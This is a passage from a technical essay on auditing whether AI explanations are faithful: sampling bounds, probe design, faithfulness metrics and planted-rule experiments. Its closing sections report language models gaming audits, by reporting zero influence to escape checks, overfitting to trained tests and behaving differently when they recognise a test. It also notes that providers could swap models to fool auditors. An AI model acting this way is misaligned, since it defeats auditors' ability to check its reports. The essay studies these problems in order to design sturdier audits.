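An auditor with only a few inputs in each region cannot make up for this by combining weak evidence from many regions. The proof uses two families of models. In one, about half of the explanations are bad, and in the other the share is higher by 4ε. If no region contains more than a few of the auditor's inputs, any pattern of outputs is equally likely in both families.

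The matching upper bound comes from a simple procedure. The auditor sets aside some explanations to check and uses the remaining inputs to count how often each one is wrong within its region. Ignoring logarithms, this needs about

1/ε² + 1/(λγ²ε²)

inputs. The two bounds match only in how they depend on λ. With λ at one in 59,049, γ at 0.3 and ε at 0.02, the lower bound is about 200 inputs and the upper bound, with its constants and logarithms, is about 180 billion. The theory therefore says much more about how the difficulty grows than about how many inputs a particular audit needs.

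Locality is also a pessimistic measure, because a single odd explanation can determine it. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) studies the closely related problem of estimating the average output in the region around each input, and its results apply directly to auditing anchors. The number of inputs required depends mainly on the size of the largest set of inputs in which none lies in another's region and each region contains both outputs. If one applicant's explanation covers a billionth of the data and everyone else shares two broad regions, λ is one in a billion, but this set has at most three inputs. Many small, separate regions still make the audit hard, which supports the 2024 result.

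### Three spheres

Accurate explanations can require tiny regions. In Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's example, the inputs have d numerical features and lie on three concentric spheres, a third on each. The model approves inputs on the inner and outer spheres and denies those on the middle one. The explanation of an approval on the outer sphere consists of a ball and a linear classifier.

A large ball contains matching patches of two neighbouring spheres, which curve together and have opposite outputs. A linear classifier has a flat boundary, so it can't separate them. It gets at least one of the two outputs wrong for at least two-thirds of the matching pairs, which makes it wrong on at least a third of the inputs in these patches. Since the patches make up at least half of the data in the ball, the local loss is at least one-sixth. The only way to do better is to use a ball that covers at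 most

3^(1 − d)

of the data. With d = 11, that is 3⁻¹⁰, or one input in 59,049.

The example is contrived because the spheres are extremely close together. With 11 features, the gap between the middle and outer spheres is about 1/434,000 of the radius, and the gap between the inner and middle spheres about 1/54 billion. If the radius were a salary of £50,000, these gaps would be about 12p and a ten-thousandth of a penny, and few lenders would reverse a decision twice over such small differences.

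Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that explanations of image classifiers probably have tiny regions too, because a map of the important pixels in one photograph gives little information about other photographs. They don't measure this, and they accept that anchors can be auditable on tables with few features.

### What choosing the inputs changes

An auditor who can run the model on new inputs doesn't have to wait for random ones to land in the right region. They can sample inside it. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, then gives the number of draws needed to estimate the local loss to within Δ, with a probability of error of at most δ:

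n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2Δ²)

An estimate within 0.05 at 95% confidence requires 738 draws. The formula doesn't depend on the number of features or the size of the region. The table compares this with random sampling for the largest region that the three-spheres result allows.

| Features | Share of the data in the region | Random inputs needed for 738 to land there, on average | Draws needed inside the region |
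| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1 in 81 | 60,000 | 738 |
| 11 | 1 in 59,049 | 44 million | 738 |
| 21 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 2.6 trillion | 738 |

A tester who only wants to rule out frequent failures needs fewer draws. As shown earlier, 59 correct predictions are enough to rule out a failure rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1% or more takes 299 draws without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. At the prices Arcuschin and colleagues paid, writing, checking, running and grading one new application costs about half a cent, so 299 would cost about $1.50 and 738 about $3.70.

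These figures are for one explanation. To estimate how many of a lender's explanations are bad, an auditor would also need to sample explanations. Checking 738 explanations with 738 draws each would take about 545,000 draws, and being confident about every one would take somewhat more.

Randomness in the model's decisions can make a faithful explanation fail the 299-draw test. If the loan model follows R0 but gives the opposite decision 10% of the time, 299 single draws will almost certainly include failures. The tester could compare the explanation with the majority decision over several draws of each input. Five draws per input aren't enough, because the majority would still be wrong for about 0.9% of inputs, and the faithful explanation would pass only 8% of the time. With 15 draws per input, or 4,485 in all, it would pass 99% of the time. The tester would need only 738 single draws to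 check instead whether the failure rate is close to the expected 10%.

Choosing each input based on earlier results can reduce the number needed even further. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives the standard example of a model with a single cut-off. If incomes are spread evenly up to £100,000, finding the cut-off to within £1,000 takes on the order of 100 random applicants, but only seven if each new income halves the remaining range. This assumes that the model always follows its rule.

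Selecting from existing records may not achieve this. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) finds that a learner who picks from a pool of random inputs has no real advantage in learning general linear rules unless the pool is exponentially large. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) finds that constructing new inputs can be strictly more powerful than picking from a pool. Learning a whole rule is harder than checking one explanation, but these results are a good reason to write new loan applications instead of only searching the lender's files.

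### Conditions for using these numbers

Both calculations require independent samples. If a language model writes 738 applications in one session, many will resemble each other, and the effective sample may be much smaller. Probes from a search for failures also don't count as independent samples. A tester who wants to stop early needs a sequential test instead of a fixed sample size.

The explanation must also state which inputs it covers, and the tester must be able to sample from them. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) uses the term "explicitly scoped rules" for explanations that meet the first requirement. For example, anyone can check whether an applicant satisfies "income above £50,000 and tenure above five years". Free-text explanations often don't meet this requirement. "Approved because income is high" leaves unclear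 where "high" begins and whether the claim covers people with large debts.

As a workaround, the tester can count an input as part of the region whenever a simulator can infer a definite output from the explanation. In Chen and colleagues' StrategyQA experiment, simulators could infer one for fewer than 60% of probes. At that rate, the tester would need more than 1,200 candidates to get 738 usable probes. The result would also depend on how the simulator interprets the explanation.

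The failure rate would also depend on where the applications come from. Dasgupta and colleagues split an income dataset into two populations, one with more high earners, and compared four kinds of explanation. Anchors scored best on one population and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, on the other. A tester should therefore report the source of the inputs along with the failure rate.

### Consistency and sufficiency

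Dasgupta and colleagues divide faithfulness into two properties. An explanation is *sufficient* if other inputs to which it applies get the same output. If a model classifies a photograph as savannah because it contains a zebra, it should classify every photograph with a zebra as savannah, including those for which the explanation given is a baobab tree. An explanation is *consistent* if other inputs that receive the same explanation get the same output. Both properties are matters of degree. An anchor's sufficiency is its precision, so the 738-draw calculation estimates sufficiency.

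Consistency can be estimated for free-text explanations that don't state a region, but only if explanations repeat. Dasgupta and colleagues' estimator groups a random sample of inputs by explanation and measures how often the outputs in each group agree. An explanation that occurs only once adds nothing to the score. They tested an explainer that highlighted every word of a film review. No two reviews were identical, so no explanation repeated, and the estimated consistency was 0 although the true consistency was 1. They also prove that if explanations never repeat, no finite sample can distinguish a perfectly consistent explainer from one that scores 0.5.

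The number of inputs needed grows with the number of distinct explanations. In one experiment, a decision tree with 2,048 possible explanations had a true consistency of 1, and the estimate reached 0.9 after 4,300 inputs. The general bound for an error of 0.1 is about 14 million inputs, so worst-case bounds can greatly overstate how many inputs are needed.

Language models rarely word two explanations identically, so a tester would have to group them by meaning, and the grouping can determine the result. For SHAP explanations on the income data, estimated consistency was 0.02 with the original numbers, 0.95 after coarse rounding and 0.15 when only the feature ranking counted. For most free-text explanations, writing probes that fit the explanation is probably more practical than waiting for it to recur.

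### When explanations make an audit cheaper

An auditor can also use explanations as evidence about the model. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor who chooses the queries and wants to know whether a model is sensitive to a particular feature, such as postcode. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If at least 1% of such pairs get different decisions, testing about 300 pairs will reveal a difference with 95% probability.

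An audit of a linear model needs only one query if the model's counterfactual explanations are truthful. The explanation is the nearest input with the opposite decision, so it lies in the direction perpendicular to the model's flat decision boundary. The difference between the two inputs is therefore proportional to the model's weights, and a feature such as postcode has no weight if it is the same in both.

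Other explanations help less reliably. Anchors give the auditor no advantage in the worst case, but in an experiment on the income data, typical anchors more than halved the number of queries. For decision trees, the explanation was the sequence of conditions that led to the decision. On a tree trained to predict credit defaults, the auditor needed an average of 54 queries to find out that the model used the applicant's sex, compared with 905 for random testing.

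All these savings depend on the explanations being truthful, which a faithfulness test can't assume. Yadav and colleagues conclude that if the provider is likely to lie, the auditor should ignore the explanations and test the feature directly. By Hoeffding's inequality, verifying an anchor's precision to within one percentage point takes up to 18,445 draws, far more than testing 300 pairs.

The single-query result also depends on knowing that the model is linear. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some behaviour on other inputs that the original output left possible. For decision trees of unlimited depth, an anchor with 95% precision rules out nothing, because the model could give any outputs on a finite set of inputs and still have that precision overall. A counterfactual that isn't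 the nearest one is also uninformative, and collecting many such explanations doesn't help. Anchors with perfect precision are informative, and so are imperfect ones if the tree's depth has a known limit.

Günther and colleagues prove this for tables of features and leave language models for future work. Their standard is also strict, because it counts only what the auditor can rule out with certainty. An anchor with 95% precision still predicts the output for a random applicant in its region 95% of the time. Sampling supports this weaker kind of claim, which is enough for most audits.

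### Whether the auditor needs to see inside the model

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the only way forward is to give the auditor more access to the model. Letting the auditor choose inputs is one form of extra access. It removes the dependence on locality without revealing the model's weights, but it fails if the provider answers the auditor's queries with a different model from the one it uses for customers. Yadav and colleagues point out that no auditor could detect this from the answers, and suggest that a trusted third party hold the model and answer the queries.

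*ExpProof* (2025) describes another partial solution, a cryptographic method that lets a provider prove it used the same model throughout and computed its explanations correctly, without revealing the model. The method can't prevent a provider from training a biased model to produce innocent-looking explanations.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access to a model helps auditors in practice. In one task, the auditor had to detect when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. They trained 1,500 small classifiers, then trained detectors to spot the swaps. Detectors given only the classifiers' yes-or-no decisions did no better than chance, however many queries they had. They did better when given the model's raw score, and better still with its internal activity.

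The results were different for estimating a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. With detectors of at least moderate size, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while internal access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues say this is because the outputs already contain the information needed to calculate the gap. Outputs also contain the information needed to test a claim like "approved because income is high" if it is read as a claim about the model's behaviour. So if an auditor can trust the model's answers, more queries will probably help more than internal access.

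## Checking that the test separates known cases

More queries help an auditor only if a failed prediction is evidence against the explanation. A prediction may instead fail because of an error in another step of the test. The best way to find out how often this happens is to run the test on models whose decision rules the auditor already knows.

### Failed predictions that are not the explanation's fault

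A faithful explanation can appear to fail for at least five reasons that have nothing to do with the explanation.

| Source of error | How it could happen in the loan example | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulator error | The simulator assumes that nobody lends to people with new jobs, so it predicts a denial where the explanation implies approval | Use several simulators, and try each on rules with known implications |
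| An edit that changes two things | Shortening the tenure also makes the application less formal | Have a second writer make the same edit independently |
| A misgraded response | "Approved, subject to an employment check" counts as a denial | Ask for a one-word decision, and grade a sample by hand |
| An unnatural input | The applicant has spent 12 years in a job that began last month | Compare it with an equally odd application whose oddity shouldn't matter |
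| The model's randomness | The model departs from its rule in 10% of draws | Repeat both the original and the probe |

These errors add up quickly. Take the best loan probe (high income, unfavoured postcode, short tenure), with weights of 50% on R0 and 25% each on R1 and R2. Suppose the simulator gets the implied decision wrong 10% of the time and a faulty edit reverses the model's decision another 10% of the time. Together with the model's own 10%, that makes three possible errors. Any two of them cancel out, so the outcome misleads the tester when one or all three occur:

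½(1 − 0.8³) = 24.4%

The probe's expected information gain falls from 0.531 to 0.198 bits. A correct prediction now raises the tester's confidence in the explanation from 50% to only 76%, rather than to 90%.

Extra draws of a probe correct only for the model's randomness, because every draw shares the same edit and prediction. At these rates, the edit or the prediction is misleading on 18% of probes, so even unlimited draws of one probe give at most 0.32 bits and can't raise confidence above 82%. One draw from each of two separately written versions gives 0.35 bits if the errors in the two versions are independent. A simulator that misreads the explanation for one version will probably misread it for the other, so each version should have its own simulator.

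Simulator error is easy to measure when the explanation is a clear rule. R0, R1 and R2 imply 24 decisions for the eight applicants, and the tester knows them all, so a simulator that gets two wrong has an error rate of about 8%. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) use a different safeguard for explanations in ordinary prose. They keep only the questions on which the simulator's own answer differs from the target model's, so the simulator can't succeed just by answering the question itself.

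CHIVE's independent re-creation is a good control for faulty edits, but it takes a fair amount of work. A placebo edit takes less work. The language model that writes the probes also rewrites the original application without changing any feature. If the target model then denies the applicant much more than 10% of the time, the rewriting itself affects the decision.

Misgrading matters most when the grader has to interpret prose. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used three graders to judge whether a model's reasoning acknowledged a planted hint, in the same 10,276 cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. A list of text patterns found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases, the same list backed by a panel of language models in 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 69.7%. For hints that appealed to the model's tendency to please, the panel's figure was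 97.3% and Sonnet's was 53.9%. Sonnet's instructions were to count a hint as acknowledged only if the reasoning treated it as a reason for the answer, not if it merely mentioned it. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first among the models under the panel but seventh under Sonnet.

A hand-graded sample can show which way a grader errs. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) studied how language models explain denied requests and labelled 200 of the explanations by hand. The automatic grader matched 95% of these labels. It was too generous in eight of its nine mistakes, so its overall scores were probably slightly too high.

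Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a model's failure to mention a hint does not by itself prove that its reasoning is unfaithful, so even a correctly graded omission may not mean the explanation is unfaithful. They recommend using other kinds of test alongside hints.

Randomness is the most familiar problem, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence. Comparing one response to the original with one response to the probe is particularly risky because either response may be atypical. If the loan model departs from its rule in 10% of draws, an edit that has no effect will appear to change the decision 18% of the time. Randomness also limits how well any explanation can score, so Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest achievable score.

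### Diagnosticity

*Diagnosticity* is how often a test scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, introduced the measure because existing tests contradicted each other. For one film review, two tests ranked the same four sets of highlighted words, and the set that came first on one test came last on the other. If u and v are two explanations of the same decision and F is the test, then

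diagnosticity of F = P(F scores u above v | u is more faithful than v)

To estimate diagnosticity, a researcher needs pairs of explanations in which one is known to be more faithful. Chan and colleagues treated random importance scores for the words in a text as the unfaithful explanation and the output of an established tool such as LIME as the faithful one. They also proved that if the explanation assumed to be more faithful really is so in each pair with probability greater than 1 − ε, the estimate is off by less than ε.

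Beating random highlighting is a low standard, though, because real unfaithful explanations usually look more reasonable than random scores. Some of the tools also find important words by removing them and checking how the output changes. The tests do something similar, so those tools may score well for reasons other than faithfulness.

### Models with known reasons

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) builds better pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations by editing the facts stored in models. In its fact-checking task, one copy of a model might be edited to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher" is therefore a faithful explanation of the first copy's answer but not of the second's. It sounds equally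 reasonable in both cases, so a test can't separate them by rewarding plausibility.

The other three tasks were analogies, counting the objects in a category, and questions that need several steps of reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava ran seven tests on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The table gives each test's lowest and highest diagnosticity across the eight combinations of task and model. CC-SHAP appears twice because it works on explanations written before or after the answer.

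| Test | What it does | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word insertion | Adds a random word and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions it | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Simulatability | Checks whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer | 0.005 | 0.077 |
| Early answering | Cuts the written reasoning short | 0.286 | 0.752 |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the reasoning with dots | 0.266 | 0.824 |
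| Adding mistakes | Puts an error into the reasoning | 0.405 | 0.599 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the reasoning | 0.509 | 0.609 |
| CC-SHAP, after the answer | Compares the words that influence the answer with those that influence the explanation | 0.345 | 0.898 |
| CC-SHAP, before the answer | Makes the same comparison for the reasoning | 0.318 | 0.939 |

No test scored significantly above 0.5 in all eight combinations. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring above 0.5 in all eight, but never by much and significantly in only five.

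#### Why word insertion scored zero

A score of 0.000 almost certainly reflects ties, not a consistent preference for the false explanation. Zaman and Srivastava count a success only when the faithful explanation scores strictly higher, so a tie counts as a failure. Word insertion gives each explanation a pass or a fail. Both explanations in a pair are tested on the same model with the same inserted word, and a sentence about Rihanna's job is very unlikely to mention a random adjective, so the two explanations get the same result.

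The loan example shows the same effect. Suppose the model follows R0, and the tester compares the true explanation with "approved because the postcode is favoured". Both explanations imply denial for the applicant with a low income, an unfavoured postcode and a new job, so they always tie and the diagnosticity is zero. They imply opposite decisions for the applicant with a high income, an unfavoured postcode and short tenure, and one draw favours the true explanation 90% of the time.

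Ties also make 0.5 the wrong benchmark for a pass-or-fail test. If such a test flipped a coin for each explanation, it would pass the faithful one and fail the unfaithful one only a quarter of the time. Zaman and Srivastava's comparison supports this reading. On Qwen's fact-checking, the filler-token test had a diagnosticity of 0.008 when they scored it by whether the answer changed, and 0.824 when they scored it by how far the answer's probability moved. A tester who can see probabilities, or estimate them from repeated draws, should therefore use them. Counting each tie as half a success would also make pass-or-fail tests easier to compare with other tests.

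Scores well below 0.5 on the finer scale are more worrying, because exact ties are rare there. Early answering scored 0.286 on Gemma's counting questions, so it usually rated the explanation that was supposed to be false as more faithful.

#### Whether the edits took hold

The explanation that was supposed to be false may sometimes have been true. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited the models by putting new facts in the prompt, with instructions to use them. A model's answer might not depend on the new fact, especially if that fact contradicts one the model has learned well. In the analogy task, for example, one copy had to complete "Athens is to Greece as Paris is to …" with a prompt that said Paris is not the capital of France. If the copy still relied on Paris being the capital, its true explanation was labelled false and its false one was labelled true.

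To check the edits, Zaman and Srivastava measured whether each edited model predicted the faithful explanation better than the unfaithful one. It did for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogies. If this result is taken at face value, Chan and colleagues' error bound on the analogy scores is larger than 0.5, which is too large to be useful. The models also disagreed most on the analogies, where CC-SHAP scored 0.939 on Gemma and 0.318 on Qwen, but neither score deserves much weight.

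The check is indirect, since a model may assign a sentence high probability because a similar one is in its prompt, even if it answers the question some other way. Changing the model's weights instead of its prompt gave a similar pattern of results across the tests, which is somewhat reassuring. A better check would be to ask both copies whether Rihanna is a researcher. The first should answer yes and the second no.

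That question is a much better test than any of the seven, because the two explanations imply different answers to it. None of the seven is designed to find such a question. In the simulatability test, for instance, another model predicts the answer to the original question, and both explanations imply the same answer. These results are therefore strong evidence against some popular tests but provide little evidence about carefully chosen counterfactual probes.

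#### Human labels

*FaithCoT-Bench* instead uses experts to label individual pieces of reasoning as faithful or unfaithful. Angdembay (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared automatic tests with these labels. When the model's answer was correct, the metric-based tests scored 0.63 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance, and a judge scored 0.83. When the answer was wrong, as it was for most of the unfaithful reasoning, no metric did detectably better than chance and the judge's score fell to 0.68.

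Expert labels cover natural cases, but experts can't observe the model's reasons directly, so their labels may partly reflect how plausible the reasoning sounds. Models with planted rules avoid this problem.

### A comparison at equal budget

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared random, information-ranked and adversarial probes on known cases using equal resources. Such an experiment would take fairly few resources and would show how much choosing probes carefully helps.

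The first step is to train copies of a language model to follow different rules for loan applications. Each copy is then paired with the same explanation, "approved because income is high", which is interpreted strictly. The explanation is true of only one copy, so its wording can't reveal whether it is faithful.

| Planted rule: approve if and only if | The explanation is | What the case tests |
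| --- | --- | --- |
| income is high (R0) | faithful | false alarms |
| the postcode is favoured (R1) | unfaithful | a false citation |
| income is high and tenure is long (R2) | unfaithful | an omission |
| income is high or tenure is long | unfaithful | whether the method moves on to a different probe |
| the application is formal | unfaithful | a rule that the tester didn't list |

Before the comparison starts, the experimenters should run each copy on all eight applicants, in formal and informal versions, to confirm that it follows its rule and measure how random its answers are. Training is probably a better way to plant the rule than an instruction in the prompt. Angdembay found that reasoning from models told to answer first and justify afterwards did not carry over to expert-labelled cases, and warns against building test data by instruction.

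Each of the three methods then gets the same budget per explanation, say 10 cents, which has to cover the full price of each probe, including choosing it. Counting only draws would favour ranking if a language model has to predict every outcome first, and would favour adversarial search if failed attempts were free. All three methods should use the same rule for turning results into a verdict, with "undecided" as an option, and the experimenters should set that rule using models other than the ones they score.

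Ranking should do best on the rules the tester has listed. A majority vote over five draws of the best loan probe gives the wrong verdict on R0, R1 or R2 about 0.9% of the time. If the tester instead picks one of the seven changed applicants at random for each draw, none of the five draws could expose the omission in 19% of audits of R2. The search should do better than ranking on the formality rule, because only the search is likely to try an informal application. The experimenters could therefore make either method win by choosing how many unlisted rules to include, so they should report results for listed and unlisted rules separately.

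Arunkumar V's study is a good example of this design because its theory predicted where a test should fail. It used seven sets of rules, including US public housing rules, for which a program can compute every decision exactly. The language models only explained decisions made under an outside system's rules, but the method carries over. In one case, a family had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, and either fact alone ruled them out. The model cited only the assets. That reason was true, but the family would still be turned down if it reduced its assets.

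Checking whether the cited reason is true should detect bad advice when a denial has one cause but not when it has several independent ones. For the smaller open-weight models, this check scored 0.93 on denials with one cause and 0.49, no better than chance, on denials with several independent causes. One set of rules served as a negative control, because its causes shared a feature and fixing any one of them could reverse the decision. The check scored 0.78 on that set. An experiment on probes should likewise include cases where a method cannot succeed. If ranking detects the formality rule when all its probes are formal, something other than the probes is revealing the answer.

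#### Scoring by error rates

Diagnosticity is the wrong final score for this experiment, because an auditor usually has only one explanation and needs to decide whether it is faithful. Suppose a test scores the faithful explanation 0.9 and the unfaithful one 0.8 on one decision, and 0.5 and 0.4 on another. Its diagnosticity is perfect because the faithful explanation scores higher in both pairs, but any threshold that accepts both faithful explanations also accepts the unfaithful one that scored 0.8.

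The results should instead show how often each method rejects faithful explanations and how often it accepts unfaithful ones. An auditor can then estimate how likely it is that an explanation that passes is faithful. If a method accepts 90% of faithful explanations and 20% of unfaithful ones, and half of all explanations are faithful, an explanation that passes has an 82% chance of being faithful. If only a fifth are faithful, the chance is 53%.

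The experimenters need about 200 explanations per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 20% and 10%. At 10 cents per explanation, testing three methods would cost $60, plus the cost of training the models. The 200 explanations should cover dozens of planted rules, because explanations from one model mostly repeat the same case.

### Overfitting to one kind of probe

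A test that separates known cases today may stop working once developers train models to pass it. The clearest evidence comes from Hase and Potts, whose method rewards a model for written reasoning that lets a simulator predict the model's answer to a changed question. They changed questions either by removing a planted hint, such as a professor's opinion, or by substituting a related question written by a language model.

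On hints, training improved the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by about 35 points. On the general questions, it improved the simulator's accuracy by about 2 points. The two figures come from separate training runs and use different measures, so the gap alone doesn't show overfitting. The score for hints is

√(recall × specificity)

where recall is the share of hint-influenced answers that the simulator detects, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears. A simulator that almost never detects a hint scores close to zero, which leaves a lot of room for improvement.

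Other results are more direct evidence. Hase and Potts found that training on one of the two kinds of change didn't help with the other. Training also carried over poorly to hints *against* an answer, such as a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the score on hints in favour of an answer rose from 34% to 72%, but the score on hints against one rose only from 53% to 57%. The training did generalise to unseen hints in favour of an answer.

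The training changed what models said about hints but not necessarily how they responded to them. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's doughnut and added that they thought it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed and gave other reasons. After training, it still gave the answer the user favored but explained it more faithfully, writing that it would normally say yes but was adjusting its answer to match the user's opinion.

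On the general questions, the simulator also improved on two of the four datasets when it couldn't see the reasoning, because the model's answers had become easier to predict. Without that control, Hase and Potts would have attributed this part of the improvement to the explanations.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, found similarly inconsistent transfer between tests that corrupt a model's written reasoning, such as by adding mistakes or replacing it with dots. Training a model to do better on one of these tests improved its score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on a second. Karvonen and colleagues' training transferred better, perhaps because it covered many kinds of edit.

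Models can also learn to avoid scrutiny if their explanations determine which probes the tester runs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, consider a model that reports how much each factor influenced its answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditor can afford to check only some factors, and penalises the model by the squared difference between the reported and measured influence. If the auditor checks factors in proportion to their reported influence, a model that reports zero for everything avoids all checks. An honest model still loses points, because measurements from a few edits are noisy. With a true influence of Δ and n edits, its average penalty per check is

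Δ(1 − Δ)/n

The solution is to choose some of the checks without looking at the report. Suppose three factors each change the decision half the time, and the auditor uses three edits per check. On those checks, an honest report loses 0.083 points on average, and a report of all zeros (complete silence) loses 0.333. If more than a quarter of all checks are chosen this way, an honest report loses fewer points overall than silence. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with explicit payoffs, language models switched almost completely between honest reports and silence when the audit rule changed.

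Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs of such recognition in their experiments.

A developer who trains on probe results should therefore keep at least one kind of probe out of training and use it to judge the explanations. For example, if the training used planted hints and single-feature edits, it would be fairer to test with real neighbouring cases and changes to several features at once.
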